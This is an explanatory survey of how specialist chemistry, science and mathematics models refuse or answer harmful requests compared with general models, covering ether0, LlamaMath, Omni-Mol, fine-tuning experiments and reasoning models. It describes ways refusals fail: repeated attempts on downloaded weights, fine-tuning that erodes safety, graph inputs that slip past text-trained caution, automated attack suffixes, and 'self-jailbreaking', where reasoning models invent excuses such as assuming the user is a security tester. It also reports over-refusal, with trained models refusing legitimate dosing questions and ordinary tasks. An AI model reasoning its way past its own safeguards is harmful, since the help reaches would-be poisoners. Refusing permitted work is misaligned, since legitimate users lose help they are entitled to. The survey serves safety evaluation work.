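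The argument about public structures is reasonable for known compounds, since anyone can look up the structure of a well-known poison and a model that writes it out adds almost no risk. The argument is much weaker for new poisons, and ether0 is a tool for designing molecules, including ones that are not in any reference book. FutureHouse acknowledges in the card that ether0 "can modulate toxicity", and suggests asking it to make a molecule less toxic. The model's training does limit how far it strays from known chemistry, since many tasks rewarded only molecules whose rings and small fragments had appeared in the source data, but it can still combine those familiar pieces into new molecules.

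FutureHouse's point about practical help concerns what chemists call tacit knowledge, the skills that people learn in the lab and seldom write down. FutureHouse says in the card that ether0 gives no more help with purification, scale-up or processing than a web search or a language model of similar size. This is consistent with the model's training, which included no problems on those subjects. The closest were 67,252 problems that asked for a single reaction to make a given molecule from purchasable ingredients, and knowing one reaction is not enough to produce a substance safely and in quantity. I find this the most convincing part of the case, although FutureHouse reports no experiment in which people tried laboratory work with the model's help.

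The comparison with "a web search or similar sized language model" also applies only to practical work. In FutureHouse's own results on molecular design, ether0 beat much larger general models and human experts. A fair estimate of ether0's marginal risk would have to consider design separately, because that is where the model adds most to what people already had.

### The remaining 20%

If ether0 refuses 80% of unsafe questions, it may still answer the other 20%. Some of those answers may be wrong or useless, since the model got only about half of the multiple-choice questions right in one of its developers' tests. The preprint does not report how many of the model's answers to unsafe questions were correct.

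For a model that people can run at home, one refusal also provides limited protection. If every attempt at a question had an independent 20% chance of getting an answer, the chance of at least one answer in $n$ attempts would be

$$1 - 0.8^n$$

That is 49% for three attempts and 89% for ten. Real attempts are not independent, since a model may always refuse one question and always answer another, in which case repeating the question would make no difference. Either way, FutureHouse cannot see or stop someone who keeps trying on a downloaded copy.

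People can also change the weights. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* discusses safeguards designed to survive further fine-tuning, and cautions against relying on them too heavily in their current form. The safety stage of ether0 was not designed to survive fine-tuning, so there is less reason to expect it to last. The download page listed one fine-tuned version of ether0, one adapter (a small add-on that changes a model's behavior) and six compressed versions. These are normal uses of an open model, and nothing on the page suggests that their makers wanted to remove refusals, but each new version may refuse at a different rate.

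*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes controlling the risks of open-weight models as unfinished technical work. One approach is to remove hazardous material from the training data before a model learns it. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tested this at Anthropic in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. FutureHouse started from a finished Mistral model, so it had no control over the pretraining data.

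The safety stage is still useful. It stops a casual user from getting an immediate answer to most dangerous questions, and it costs a small fraction of what the chemistry training does. The 80% rate would be quite good for an inexpensive precaution if the developers are right that their model adds little risk, but poor for the only barrier to a highly dangerous capability.

### Closed models and vetted users

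FutureHouse also offers ether0 through Phoenix, a chemistry agent on its own platform. In the announcement, Narayanan and colleagues write that they monitor and filter the scientific agents there. But people can also download ether0 and run it without that monitoring. A person with bad intentions would presumably choose the download, so the monitoring mainly protects against misuse by people who lack the skill or equipment to run a 24-billion-parameter model.

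Companies that keep their weights private can use more safeguards. *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from the industry body the Frontier Model Forum, describes the approach in leading AI developers' safety frameworks. Under these frameworks, a developer first assesses whether a model is capable enough that it could enable extreme harm. If so, the developer applies safeguards such as training the model to be harmless, teaching it to refuse, and monitoring its inputs and outputs. Only the safeguards built in through training can remain in place when someone downloads the weights.

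OpenAI applied this approach to ChatGPT Agent, a general product that can carry out tasks on a computer. In its 2025 system card, a safety document released with the product, OpenAI treated it as a precaution as having high capability in biology and chemistry. Anthropic similarly turned on stronger protections for its general model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make weapons. FutureHouse reports no comparable assessment for ether0. It bases its safety argument on what the model was trained to do. This takes less work and may be adequate for a small chemistry model, but it gives outsiders less to check.

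These protections can obstruct legitimate scientists. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, argues that the same question may be harmless from one person and dangerous from another, so a system often cannot correctly decide whether to answer from the request alone. A researcher developing an antidote and a would-be poisoner might both ask how a toxin acts. Wybitul proposes giving dual-use answers only to verified users.

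OpenAI put a version of this idea into practice with GPT-5 in August 2025, when it introduced a special access program in which vetted customers in fields such as biodefense and the life sciences could use a less restricted version of the model. OpenAI therefore makes much of the safety decision when it chooses the customers. A low refusal rate in this version would be intentional, and comparing it with ether0's 80% would be misleading without considering who could use each model.

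Vetting favors established companies and universities, which can prove their identity and purpose more easily than independent researchers or small laboratories in countries where the provider has few contacts. Open weights avoid that problem and let scientists work with confidential molecules on their own machines. Those are good reasons to publish a model like ether0, whose developer, FutureHouse, sees little added danger. They would be much weaker for a model that could reliably design new toxic compounds, because FutureHouse could not take the weights back if it had misjudged the danger.

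## How specialist and general models answer harmful requests

Anyone can test an open-weight specialist model by sending it harmful requests and judging the replies, even if its developer never did. Few researchers have done this. Some count refusals, while others count unsafe answers. The two rates don't always add up to 100%, because a weak model may respond with nonsense, which is neither a refusal nor an unsafe answer.

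### Mathematics models on standard harmful requests

The most useful test of mathematics models is still the one in *Safety Arithmetic* (2024), though it is fairly old. Hazra, Layek and colleagues gave five standard sets of harmful requests to general and specialist models of about 7 billion parameters, and had GPT-4 judge whether each reply was unsafe. They were mainly testing a method for making models safer, but they also published scores for the unmodified models. The table shows the percentage of unsafe replies, with each mathematics model to the right of a general model of the same size.

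| Request set | Llama-2-chat (general) | LlamaMath | Mistral-7B-Instruct (general) | WizardMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 19.8 | 56.7 | 61.0 | 79.6 |
| DangerousQA | 8.5 | 27.0 | 59.0 | 76.5 |
| HarmfulQA | 24.0 | 42.2 | 49.7 | 63.0 |
| NicheHazardQA | 31.6 | 46.5 | 41.1 | 62.3 |
| HEx-PHI | 42.4 | 64.2 | 54.6 | 77.3 |
| Average | 25.3 | 47.3 | 53.1 | 71.7 |

Both mathematics models did worse than the general models paired with them on all five sets. The comparison of LlamaMath with Llama-2-chat is the better evidence of what mathematics training did. *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (2024) produced LlamaMath by fine-tuning Llama-2 on mathematics, did the same for other subjects, and compared the results with the original, so Llama-2-chat is very probably LlamaMath's starting model. LlamaMath's average rate of unsafe replies was almost double that of Llama-2-chat. WizardMath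 and Mistral-7B-Instruct are the same size, but neither is a further-trained version of the other, so the gap between them is weak evidence of the effect of mathematics training.

The results in the table don't fit a simple rule about specialists. LlamaMath, a specialist model, gave fewer unsafe replies than the general model Mistral-7B-Instruct on three of the five sets. Llama-2-chat was unusually cautious, and LlamaMath seems to have kept enough of that caution to do better on those sets than Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had little.

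Some of the caution LlamaMath lost was excessive. Hazra and colleagues also tested harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Llama-2-chat refused 17.8% of these and LlamaMath 10.4%. Mathematics training thus reduced needless refusals by about 7 percentage points, but it increased unsafe replies by 22 points. WizardMath refused 6.1% of the harmless requests and Mistral-7B-Instruct 5.2%. WizardMath therefore still refused some requests, but seldom the harmful ones.

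These percentages are comparable only within a study. On HarmfulQA, Hazra and colleagues found that 24% of Llama-2-chat's replies were unsafe, while the Homer Simpson paper reports 1.5% for Llama-2 on a set of the same name. Mathematics fine-tuning raised the rate in both studies. Hazra and colleagues found a rate of 42.2% for LlamaMath. In the Homer Simpson tests, the rate rose to 5.6% when fine-tuning changed all the model's weights and to 16.5% when it trained only a small part. Comparing Llama-2's 1.5% from one paper with LlamaMath's 42.2% from the other would wrongly suggest that mathematics training made unsafe replies 28 times as common.

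There are few published tests of this kind, and there seem to be none for Lean provers such as Goedel-Prover and Leanstral. Most of the other evidence on mathematics models comes from experiments in which researchers train the specialist model themselves.

In the blog post *i tried to teach a math ai to say no*, an independent developer, habib, wrote 28 requests for harmful calculations and gave them to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct. Eleven were fairly plainly harmful, and 17 were harder to recognize as harmful. The model refused none. This is weak evidence, since a model that refuses 10% of such requests would still refuse none of 28 about one time in twenty. The test is interesting mainly because the requests were about mathematics, where a specialist model's skill could be of some use to the person asking.

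habib then taught the model to refuse. Fine-tuning on 936 examples, including 300 refusals, raised the refusal rate on the 17 harder requests to 71%. Reinforcement learning raised it to 82%, and training on answers that another model had criticized and revised raised it to 88%, or 15 of 17. Accuracy on school arithmetic problems fell only from 83% to 80%. The larger cost was over-refusal. By the end the model refused a third of the legitimate questions that sounded dangerous, such as ordinary dosing calculations by hospital staff.

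The reward explains some of this. habib gave 1 point for a correct solution, 1 point for refusing a harmful request, and a penalty for refusing a legitimate one. With a penalty of half a point, the model learned to refuse everything. With a penalty of 2 points, it solved problems again but still refused too often. The trained model also withstood all 96 attempts to trick it into answering, but a model that refuses a third of awkward legitimate questions should do well on such a test.

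### Word problems with harmful stories

In *SAFEMATH*, Basu, Mitra and colleagues (2026) studied word problems, which are closer to a mathematics model's normal work. They worried that if a child typed in a problem with an ugly story, an AI tutor might repeat the story in its explanation.

The ToxicGSM dataset is based on about 4,000 problems from GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school arithmetic problems. The chosen problems take two or three steps to solve. A language model without safety training rewrote their stories to include violence, fraud, hatred and other harmful themes, but left the arithmetic unchanged. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct then checked that each new problem made sense, and solved it. The final dataset contains the remaining problems, about 1,920, which people checked by hand.

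This procedure biases the dataset slightly. It excluded any problem that Qwen2.5-Math refused, so ToxicGSM contains only harmful stories that this one mathematics specialist worked through.

Basu and colleagues gave the problems to four mathematics specialists and one general model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The specialists were DeepSeekMath, Qwen2-Math and two sizes of OpenMath2-Llama, which other researchers had fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 base models. All five solved most of the problems, from 77.7% for Qwen3 to 86.9% for DeepSeekMath. A refusal would contain the right answer only by luck, so DeepSeekMath refused at most about 13% of the problems and Qwen3 at most about 22%. Qwen3's score was almost the same as Qwen2-Math's 78.2%, so there is no sign that the general model was much more likely to refuse.

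An instruction to respond safely cut Qwen3's accuracy from 77.7% to 49.0%, while the accuracy of DeepSeekMath and both OpenMath2-Llama models improved slightly or considerably. Perhaps the instruction led Qwen3 to decline, while the OpenMath2-Llama models, which were built from base models, had not learned to do so. But a change in how Qwen3 formatted its answers could also have lowered its score.

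Six undergraduates read OpenMath2-Llama-8B's answers to 200 randomly chosen problems and marked each answer safe or unsafe. By majority vote, 40.5% of the answers were safe. The students mostly agreed, with an agreement score of 0.76 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The 40.5% figure is the share of the model's mathematically correct answers that were safe, not a refusal rate. Basu and colleagues wanted the model to solve the problem and leave the harmful story out of the explanation. They count a solution that retells the story as unsafe, a bare number as safe, and a refusal as a failure to do the mathematics. The result therefore mostly measures how often the model repeats harmful content that the user has already typed, which matters for a children's tutor but has little bearing on whether the same model would help an adult commit a crime.

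The authors' remedy, steering, changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it writes, without retraining it. They fed the model pairs of texts, each with the same harmful question but one with a safe answer and one with a harmful answer. The main direction in which the activations differed became a safety vector, $v_{\text{safe}}$. Pairs of correct and incorrect solutions gave a mathematics vector, $v_{\text{math}}$, in the same way. At every layer and for every token, the method replaces the activation $h$ with

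$$h' = h + \alpha\, v_{\text{math}} + \beta\, v_{\text{safe}}$$

and then rescales $h'$ to the length of $h$, so that later layers receive numbers of the usual size. With $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the share of safe answers from OpenMath2-Llama-8B rose from 40.5% to 50%, or by 19 problems out of 200. Accuracy on the full dataset rose from 84.9% to 89.8%. The authors tried 16 combinations of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and chose the best, which probably flatters the gain in accuracy a little. They think that steering draws the model's attention away from the harmful words and towards the numbers, and an analysis of which words influenced the answers supports this.

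### Science models against newer general models

*SciTrust 2.0* (Herron, Yin and Wang, 2025), from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, compared four science specialists (SciGLM, Galactica, FORGE and Darwin) with three general models (OpenAI's o4-mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout). On part of HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the general models were safer overall, and the specialists did particularly badly on requests about biological and chemical weapons. The paper adds that SciSafeEval, an earlier benchmark with 31,840 scientific safety questions, also found general models safer.

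The ranking is believable, but the comparison is uneven. Darwin has 7 billion parameters and is based on Meta's original LLaMA, a base model. Oak Ridge trained FORGE on scientific articles. Both were compared with commercial assistants from companies that spend heavily on safety training. A small general model from the same period as Darwin might have done just as badly.

Some of the specialists were also too weak for their unsafe answers to matter much. When asked college chemistry questions without worked examples, FORGE scored 20.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. HarmBench counts a harmful reply as a successful attack, but a model this weak in chemistry would be little help to a would-be poisoner.

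Herron and colleagues ran a second safety test, which had the opposite result. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, uses multiple-choice questions to measure hazardous knowledge, and a lower score counts as safer. o4-mini scored highest, followed by Claude Sonnet 3.7 and then Galactica, so the commercial general models ranked as the most dangerous even though they gave away less hazardous information. What a model gives away is probably the better measure if people use it through a company's website. Knowledge matters more for models with open weights, since users can try to train refusals away.

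### Molecular models that also read graphs

In chemistry, *SafeMol* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran a fairer test by giving specialist and general models the same harmful requests and also checking what else they refused. The specialists were Omni-Mol v2 and ReactXT, language models that can also take as input a molecular graph, a map of a molecule's atoms and the bonds between them.

The team's benchmark, SafeMolBench, has 3,702 samples and covers 618 hazardous molecules as well as safe ones. Some samples are requests for an experimental procedure involving a hazardous molecule, which the model should refuse. Others are legitimate questions about a hazardous molecule, which it should answer. The rest are ordinary tasks on safe molecules. This design can detect a model that refuses any request involving a compound it recognizes as dangerous.

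In the table, an attempt is any reply to a harmful request that isn't a refusal, and a usable reply gives a workable procedure. A language model made these judgments, and nobody tried the procedures in a laboratory.

| Model and input | Harmful requests attempted | Usable harmful replies | Legitimate hazard questions refused | Ordinary tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, text | 64% | 36% | 0% | 14.8% |
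| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, text | 0% | 0% | 37.3% | 100% |
| Omni-Mol v2, text | 50% | 38% | 2% | 0% |
| Omni-Mol v2, text and graph | 92% | 66% | 5% | 0% |
| ReactXT, text | 83% | 27% | Not reported | 0.8% |
| ReactXT, text and graph | 46% | 0% | Not reported | 0% |

With text alone, Omni-Mol did better than one might expect of a specialist. It refused half of the harmful requests and none of the ordinary tasks, while GPT-4o refused 36% and 15% respectively. The harmful-request figures are all whole percentages, which suggests that there were about 100 such requests. With that many, a 14-point gap is only just larger than chance would explain. Omni-Mol was also better at chemistry. It produced usable procedures in 38 of its 50 attempts, compared with 36 of 64 for GPT-4o, so the two models gave almost the same number of harmful answers.

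Omni-Mol refused only 8% of harmful requests when they came with a molecular graph. It had evidently learned some caution about text that did not extend to graphs. A text-only safety test would have missed this, even though graph input is the main reason to use a model like Omni-Mol.

ReactXT attempted fewer harmful requests with a graph than without one because the graph made it worse at writing procedures in general, not because it was more cautious. On ordinary tasks, one measure of how closely its procedures matched the reference answers fell from 0.35 without a graph to 0.07 with one.

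Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct attempted none of the harmful requests in the first two columns, but it also refused every ordinary task. It still answered most of the legitimate questions about hazardous molecules, so it seems to have refused requests for experimental procedures in general, whether for a poison or for something harmless. Wang and colleagues included it to show how a language model behaves before molecular training, so it may well be the model that Omni-Mol came from. If so, molecular training raised the attempt rate from 0% to 50%, but it also taught the model to do the ordinary tasks it used to refuse.

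### What it cost to make Omni-Mol refuse

Wang and colleagues then trained the specialists to refuse harmful requests. They left the main language model and the part that reads graphs unchanged, and trained a small add-on to the language model together with the projector, which translates graphs into a form the language model can use. The training minimizes a sum of four errors:

$$L = L_{\text{answer}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{match}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{hazard}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{intent}}$$

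The first term, $L_{\text{answer}}$, is small when the model gives the intended response, which is a refusal for a harmful request and a helpful answer otherwise. $L_{\text{match}}$ is small when the internal representations of graphs and text have similar distributions, which makes a refusal learned from one kind of input more likely to work for the other. The last two terms train small classifiers to recognize whether a molecule is hazardous and whether the user wants a procedure. A request is a problem only when both are true, so it makes sense to teach the two distinctions separately. The $\lambda$ values set the weight of each extra term.

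After this training, Omni-Mol attempted none of the harmful requests in text and 2% of those with a graph. It refused slightly fewer legitimate questions about hazardous molecules than before. But it refused 15.6% of ordinary tasks in text and 10.7% of those with a graph, although it had refused none before. The model kept more than 80% of its original performance on 14 of 16 molecular tasks, and the largest losses were on numerical tasks.

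ReactXT had a much larger increase in refusals of ordinary tasks. Its attempts at harmful requests fell from 83% to 9% in text and from 46% to 12% with a graph, but it refused 37.7% and 35.3% of ordinary tasks. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because ReactXT specializes in a single task. If so, the narrowest models may be the hardest to teach to refuse selectively, since they have had little practice at distinguishing between kinds of requests.

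The team also trained Omni-Mol on only one kind of input at a time. After training on text alone, it attempted 13% of harmful requests in text but 94% of those with a graph, which was no better than the untrained model. Training on graphs alone carried over to text in a sense, because the model attempted 1% of harmful text requests, but it also refused 75% of ordinary ones.

The full method has less of an advantage over plain refusal training than Wang and colleagues imply. They stress that without the matching term, the model attempted 16% of harmful requests with a graph, up from 2%. But a version with neither the matching term nor the classifiers attempted no harmful requests. It refused 18.0% of ordinary text tasks and 14.8% of ordinary tasks with a graph, compared with 15.6% and 10.7% for the full method. The matching term and classifiers therefore mainly reduced over-refusal by a few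 percentage points, and a developer with little time could get most of the benefit from the small add-on and good examples. About 2,000 examples, roughly 0.14% of the data used to train Omni-Mol, were enough for most of the gain in safety.

### General models are a moving baseline

Whether a specialist's refusal rate looks good or bad depends on the general model it is compared with, and general models differ greatly in how often they refuse harmful chemistry questions. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B refused 92.7% of them, while most of the other models refused far fewer. On a different chemistry set, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 31.1% and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, refused 33.7%. These models are now old, but many specialists are built on models of that generation.

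*ChemGuard-MS* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 newer models in June 2026. It used 100 risk-group compounds from records of controlled drugs, toxic chemicals and similar substances, and 200 reference compounds that had been inactive in a series of toxicity tests. Each model got separate requests to identify a compound, describe what it does, help someone make or obtain it, and suggest a similar compound with the same function. People labelled the replies.

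The models gave substantive help with making or obtaining 74.8% of the risk-group compounds and 90.5% of the reference compounds. They explicitly refused 22.1% of requests about the risk group and 6.1% of requests about the reference group. On average, then, the models treated the two groups differently, but not by a large margin. The 74.8% figure probably overstates the danger, because the risk group came from a collection made up mostly of medicines and psychoactive drugs, and because partial help counted as help even if it would not have been enough in a laboratory.

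The 22 models also differed widely, so their average describes none of them very well. Claude models helped with 94% to 100% of risk-group compounds, DeepSeek models with 87% to 94%, GPT-5.5 with 34% and the two Gemini models with 10% to 15%. But the Gemini models fulfilled at least 95% of requests for a similar compound with the same function, and GPT-5.5 fulfilled 89%. Whether these three models refused depended more on the kind of request than on the underlying chemistry.

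Shao, Li and colleagues also checked whether models that know a compound is controlled are more careful with it. Models helped in 73.2% of cases where they had mentioned the compound's legal status in the identification task, and in 77.8% of cases where they had not. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 17 percentage points less help to 8 points more, so knowing the law may have made no difference. This suggests that ether0, whose developers trained it on thousands of questions about chemical hazards, could recognize a dangerous molecule and still help with it.

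The study's safeguard runs outside the model. It checks the molecule against official lists and compares its structure with those of known dangerous molecules. A classifier with 0.8 billion parameters then labels the request as seeking a description, safety advice, help making the compound or help obtaining it. The system blocks a request only if the molecule looks risky and the user wants to make or obtain it, and it holds uncertain cases for review. In a test with 82 risky compounds, it blocked 93.9% of requests to make or obtain them and held the rest, while allowing 98.3% of requests for descriptions or safety advice. It also blocked or held 25.1% of requests to make or obtain the reference compounds. The test requests came from fixed templates whose wording the team had examined during development, so the system would probably make more mistakes with real users.

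General-purpose safety filters were much worse at distinguishing the two groups of compounds. In a set of deliberately reworded requests, Llama Guard let through 74.0% of those about risk-group compounds and only 65.9% of those about harmless ones. Two other filters let through more than 90% of both.

### An index for selective refusal

Small Llama's perfect score on harmful requests shows why a refusal rate needs a companion figure. Wang, Tyrin and Boiko (2026), in *onepot-Bench 0*, combine the two in what they call an alignment index. They work at Onepot AI, a company that runs an automated chemistry laboratory, so needless refusals cost them time. Their index is

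$$A = \sqrt{c \times q}$$

where $c$ is the share of benign targets that the model helps with and $q$ is the share of controlled targets that it refuses, averaged over five categories from substances banned in sport to chemical weapons. This is a geometric mean. A model that helps with 95% of benign targets and refuses 80% of controlled ones gets

$$A = \sqrt{0.95 \times 0.80} = \sqrt{0.76} \approx 0.87$$

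A model that refuses everything has $c = 0$, and one that answers everything has $q = 0$, so both have $A = 0$. An ordinary average would give each model 0.5.

The team asked 11 models how to make each of 282 target molecules, 50 of which were benign. GPT-5.5 had the highest index, about 0.85, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with 0.84. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had the highest refusal rate. It refused almost every controlled target, but it also refused about 95% of benign ones, and its index was about 0.23. DeepSeek V4 Flash refused almost nothing, and its index was close to zero.

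A second set, made up of 201 designer drugs, tested whether the models could recognize less familiar compounds. Fable 5 scored 0.80, but GPT-5.5 fell to 0.67. Wang, Tyrin and Boiko suspect that GPT-5.5 was largely recognizing known molecules instead of judging the danger of new ones. This is a particular concern for a specialist model that designs molecules, since most of its output will be unfamiliar.

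The index counts refusing a harmless request as just as bad as helping with a controlled one, which is reasonable for a substance banned in sport but wrong for a nerve agent. It also leaves out partial disclosures, in which a model gives some useful chemistry before it refuses. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol made partial disclosures in about 22% of its replies about controlled targets. Its reported refusal rate of 63% covers only the remaining replies, so roughly 49% of all its replies were clean refusals and 29% were answers.

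A model's results also depend on its settings and on how the request identifies the molecule, so a single figure can't fully describe them. More reasoning raised GPT-5.5's refusal rate on controlled targets by about 14 percentage points and lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's by about 7. Changing how the request identified the molecule shifted results in different directions for different kinds of compound.

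onepot-Bench also includes a specialist. GPT-Rosalind is an OpenAI science model with restricted access and lowered safeguards. It refused 16% to 19% of controlled targets, depending on the reasoning setting, while GPT-5.5 refused 78% to 85%. GPT-Rosalind was a little more helpful with benign targets, but GPT-5.5 already refused only 3% to 7% of those. Nor was the specialist better at the benchmark's basic chemistry questions, where it scored 88.5% at its highest setting and GPT-5.5 scored 92.5%. That may reflect the choice of questions, since counting rings in a molecule is hardly the work for which a company would license a restricted model.

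### Which comparisons are like for like

Two models' refusal rates are comparable only if the models faced the same requests under the same scoring. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, was one of the strictest models in the ChemGuard-MS audit, where it gave substantive help with only 10% of risk-group compounds, but one of the most permissive in onepot-Bench, where it refused no more than 20% of controlled targets. Nothing suggests that Google changed the model between the tests, so the gap apparently came from differences in the two chemistry studies' compounds, wording and scoring.

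So ether0's 80% refusal rate on its developers' own questions cannot be compared with GPT-5.5's 85% or Omni-Mol's 50%. For comparisons within one study, it also matters whether the specialist was built from the general model it is compared with.

| Pair | Same requests and scoring | General model is the starting model | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat and LlamaMath | Yes | Very probably | Small models from 2023 and 2024 |
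| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Omni-Mol, text only | Yes | Possibly | The small Llama also refused all ordinary tasks |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-Rosalind | Yes | Unknown | OpenAI lowered the specialist's safeguards on purpose |
| GPT-4o and Omni-Mol, text only | Yes | No | About 100 harmful requests |
| Commercial assistants and the SciTrust specialists | Yes | No | Very different sizes, ages and budgets |
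| Qwen3-4B and the SafeMath specialists | Yes | No | Measures repeated content, not refusal |

LlamaMath is the only specialist here with fairly clean evidence of lost refusals. The comparison between GPT-5.5 and GPT-Rosalind is also clean, but it shows the effect of a company's decision about whom to serve.

Comparing the other pairs can still show whether someone choosing between two existing models would get more harmful help from the specialist. The result depends heavily on which general model is the alternative. In onepot-Bench, general models refused anywhere from almost none to almost all of the controlled targets, a wider range than the gap between any specialist and general model in the table. In 2026, someone could get chemistry help with little scrutiny from DeepSeek V4 Flash, a general model.

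## Experiments on how specialist training changes refusal

The gap between LlamaMath and Llama-2-chat suggests that mathematics training can weaken refusal, but this is one comparison of small, old models. Researchers can get better evidence by taking a model that already refuses harmful requests, training it on harmless data from one domain, and giving it the same requests before and after.

### Fine-tuning on harmless examples

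Qi, Zeng and colleagues drew attention to the problem in 2023. According to *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026), they found that a small number of deliberately harmful examples could undo a model's safety training, and that ordinary fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of harmless instructions and answers, could also weaken it. Those collections cover general tasks, so the finding was about further training in general, not specialization.

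*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports the same effect for 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 and Mistral models after fine-tuning on school arithmetic, code, or sentences labeled by sentiment. The Llama-2 result is weaker because the paper describes a model with safety training, but its footnote links to the base version, which has none. If the researchers used the base version, it would have refused few requests even before fine-tuning.

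In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) fine-tuned two models on harmless data and then tested them on three standard sets of harmful requests. The training data were GSM8K arithmetic problems, MedQA medical exam questions, or OpenOrca general instructions. In ordinary fine-tuning, they trained a small set of added weights and left the original weights unchanged. They also tried their own method, RefusalGuard, which penalizes changes to the internal features linked to refusal. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each model refused after training.

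| Model and training data | Method | AdvBench | DirectHarm4 | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, arithmetic | Ordinary | 58.0 | 61.0 | 54.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, arithmetic | RefusalGuard | 95.0 | 93.0 | 94.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, arithmetic | Ordinary | 64.0 | 66.0 | 61.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, arithmetic | RefusalGuard | 96.5 | 95.0 | 95.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, medicine | Ordinary | 65.0 | 67.0 | 62.0 |
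| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, medicine | RefusalGuard | 96.0 | 94.8 | 95.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, general | Ordinary | 63.0 | 65.5 | 60.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, general | RefusalGuard | 95.2 | 94.5 | 95.0 |

The tables for these experiments leave out the refusal rates before training. A separate table that tracks the model during training shows that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 7% of harmful requests at the start, which implies that it refused about 93%. Ordinary fine-tuning on arithmetic or medicine therefore seems to have lowered its refusal rate by roughly 30 percentage points. The 93% is approximate because the table does not specify which set of requests was used, and there is no equivalent figure for Gemma.

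Fine-tuning the Llama model on arithmetic, medical or general instruction data reduced its refusals by almost exactly the same amount. This suggests that the cause was further fine-tuning itself, and that a specialist model is at risk mainly because its developer has trained it further. Deliberately harmful data reduced refusals far more. After fine-tuning on only ten harmful examples, the same model refused between 25% and 31% of requests.

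RefusalGuard kept most of the refusals, with slightly lower accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning. The Llama model scored 79.3% rather than 81.0% on arithmetic, and 77.5% rather than 79.2% on medicine. Asif and Amiri did not measure over-refusal, so some of the high refusal rates could reflect a model that had become too cautious about anything that sounded dangerous.

A model fine-tuned on harmless data can refuse plain harmful requests and still be vulnerable to attack. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, tested a medical model that other researchers had fine-tuned from Llama-2-chat. It refused all 100 plain harmful requests from AdvBench. An automated attack that searches for text to add to a request still succeeded 31% of the time, so testing with plain requests alone would have missed this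 weakness.

The form of the training data also affects safety. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes earlier work that searched harmless datasets for the examples that most damaged safety. These tended to contain lists, bullet points or mathematical formats, which is a concern for developers of mathematics models. *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* (2025) found that just reformatting the answers in a harmless dataset could make the trained model safer or less safe.

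### Models that reason their way to compliance

Many recent mathematics models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) tested nine open models to study how training models to reason this way on harmless problems affects refusal.

| Reasoning model | Starting model, as listed | Type of training | Training data, where described |
|---|---|---|---|
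| s1.1 (7B, 14B and 32B) | Qwen2.5-Instruct | Imitation | 1,000 science, mathematics and puzzle problems |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-7B | Qwen | Imitation | |
| R1-Distilled-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1 | Imitation | |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning (3.8B) | Phi-4-mini | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | |
| rStar-Coder-Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3 | Unknown | Programming problems |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Instruct, by way of R1-Distilled-Qwen | Reinforcement learning | |
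| UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL | Qwen3 | Reinforcement learning | 47,000 mathematics problems |

"Imitation" here means fine-tuning on worked solutions. Yong and Bach gave each reasoning model and its starting model the 313 harmful requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark. The starting models gave unsafe answers to fewer than 5% of the requests, compared with between 60% and 95% for the reasoning models.

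In many cases, the model's own reasoning included an excuse for answering. For example, a model asked for help with a theft might first write that theft is a crime, then assume that the user is a security professional testing a shop's defenses, although the user had not said so, and then answer in full. Other models assumed that the request was for a story, or that the user lived in a country where the act was legal. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking, after the "jailbreak" prompts that people write to get past a model's refusals.

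The models could still identify harmful requests. When Yong and Bach asked s1.1 and two other models whether the requests were safe or unsafe, the models answered correctly 95% to 99% of the time. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the reasoning described the request as harmful or illegal. Yong and Bach also searched the s1.1 training data for the usual excuses, such as "maybe the user" and "hypothetical", and found none, so the model had not copied the habit from its examples.

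Self-jailbreaking explains only some of the unsafe answers. The researchers used GPT-5 to detect these excuses, and it found them in roughly 20% to 60% of the unsafe answers, depending on the model. Its judgments closely matched human labels, with precision and recall of about 93%. The other unsafe answers may come from the same kind of loss that Asif and Amiri found.

The 60% to 95% range also depends on a strict definition of safety. GPT-5 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and Yong and Bach counted anything above 1 as unsafe, including answers that scored 2 because they were mostly unhelpful but contained one useful detail. However, in 102 self-jailbreaking cases that the researchers checked by hand, about 90% of the answers scored 3, which means they gave an accurate outline with some specific details.

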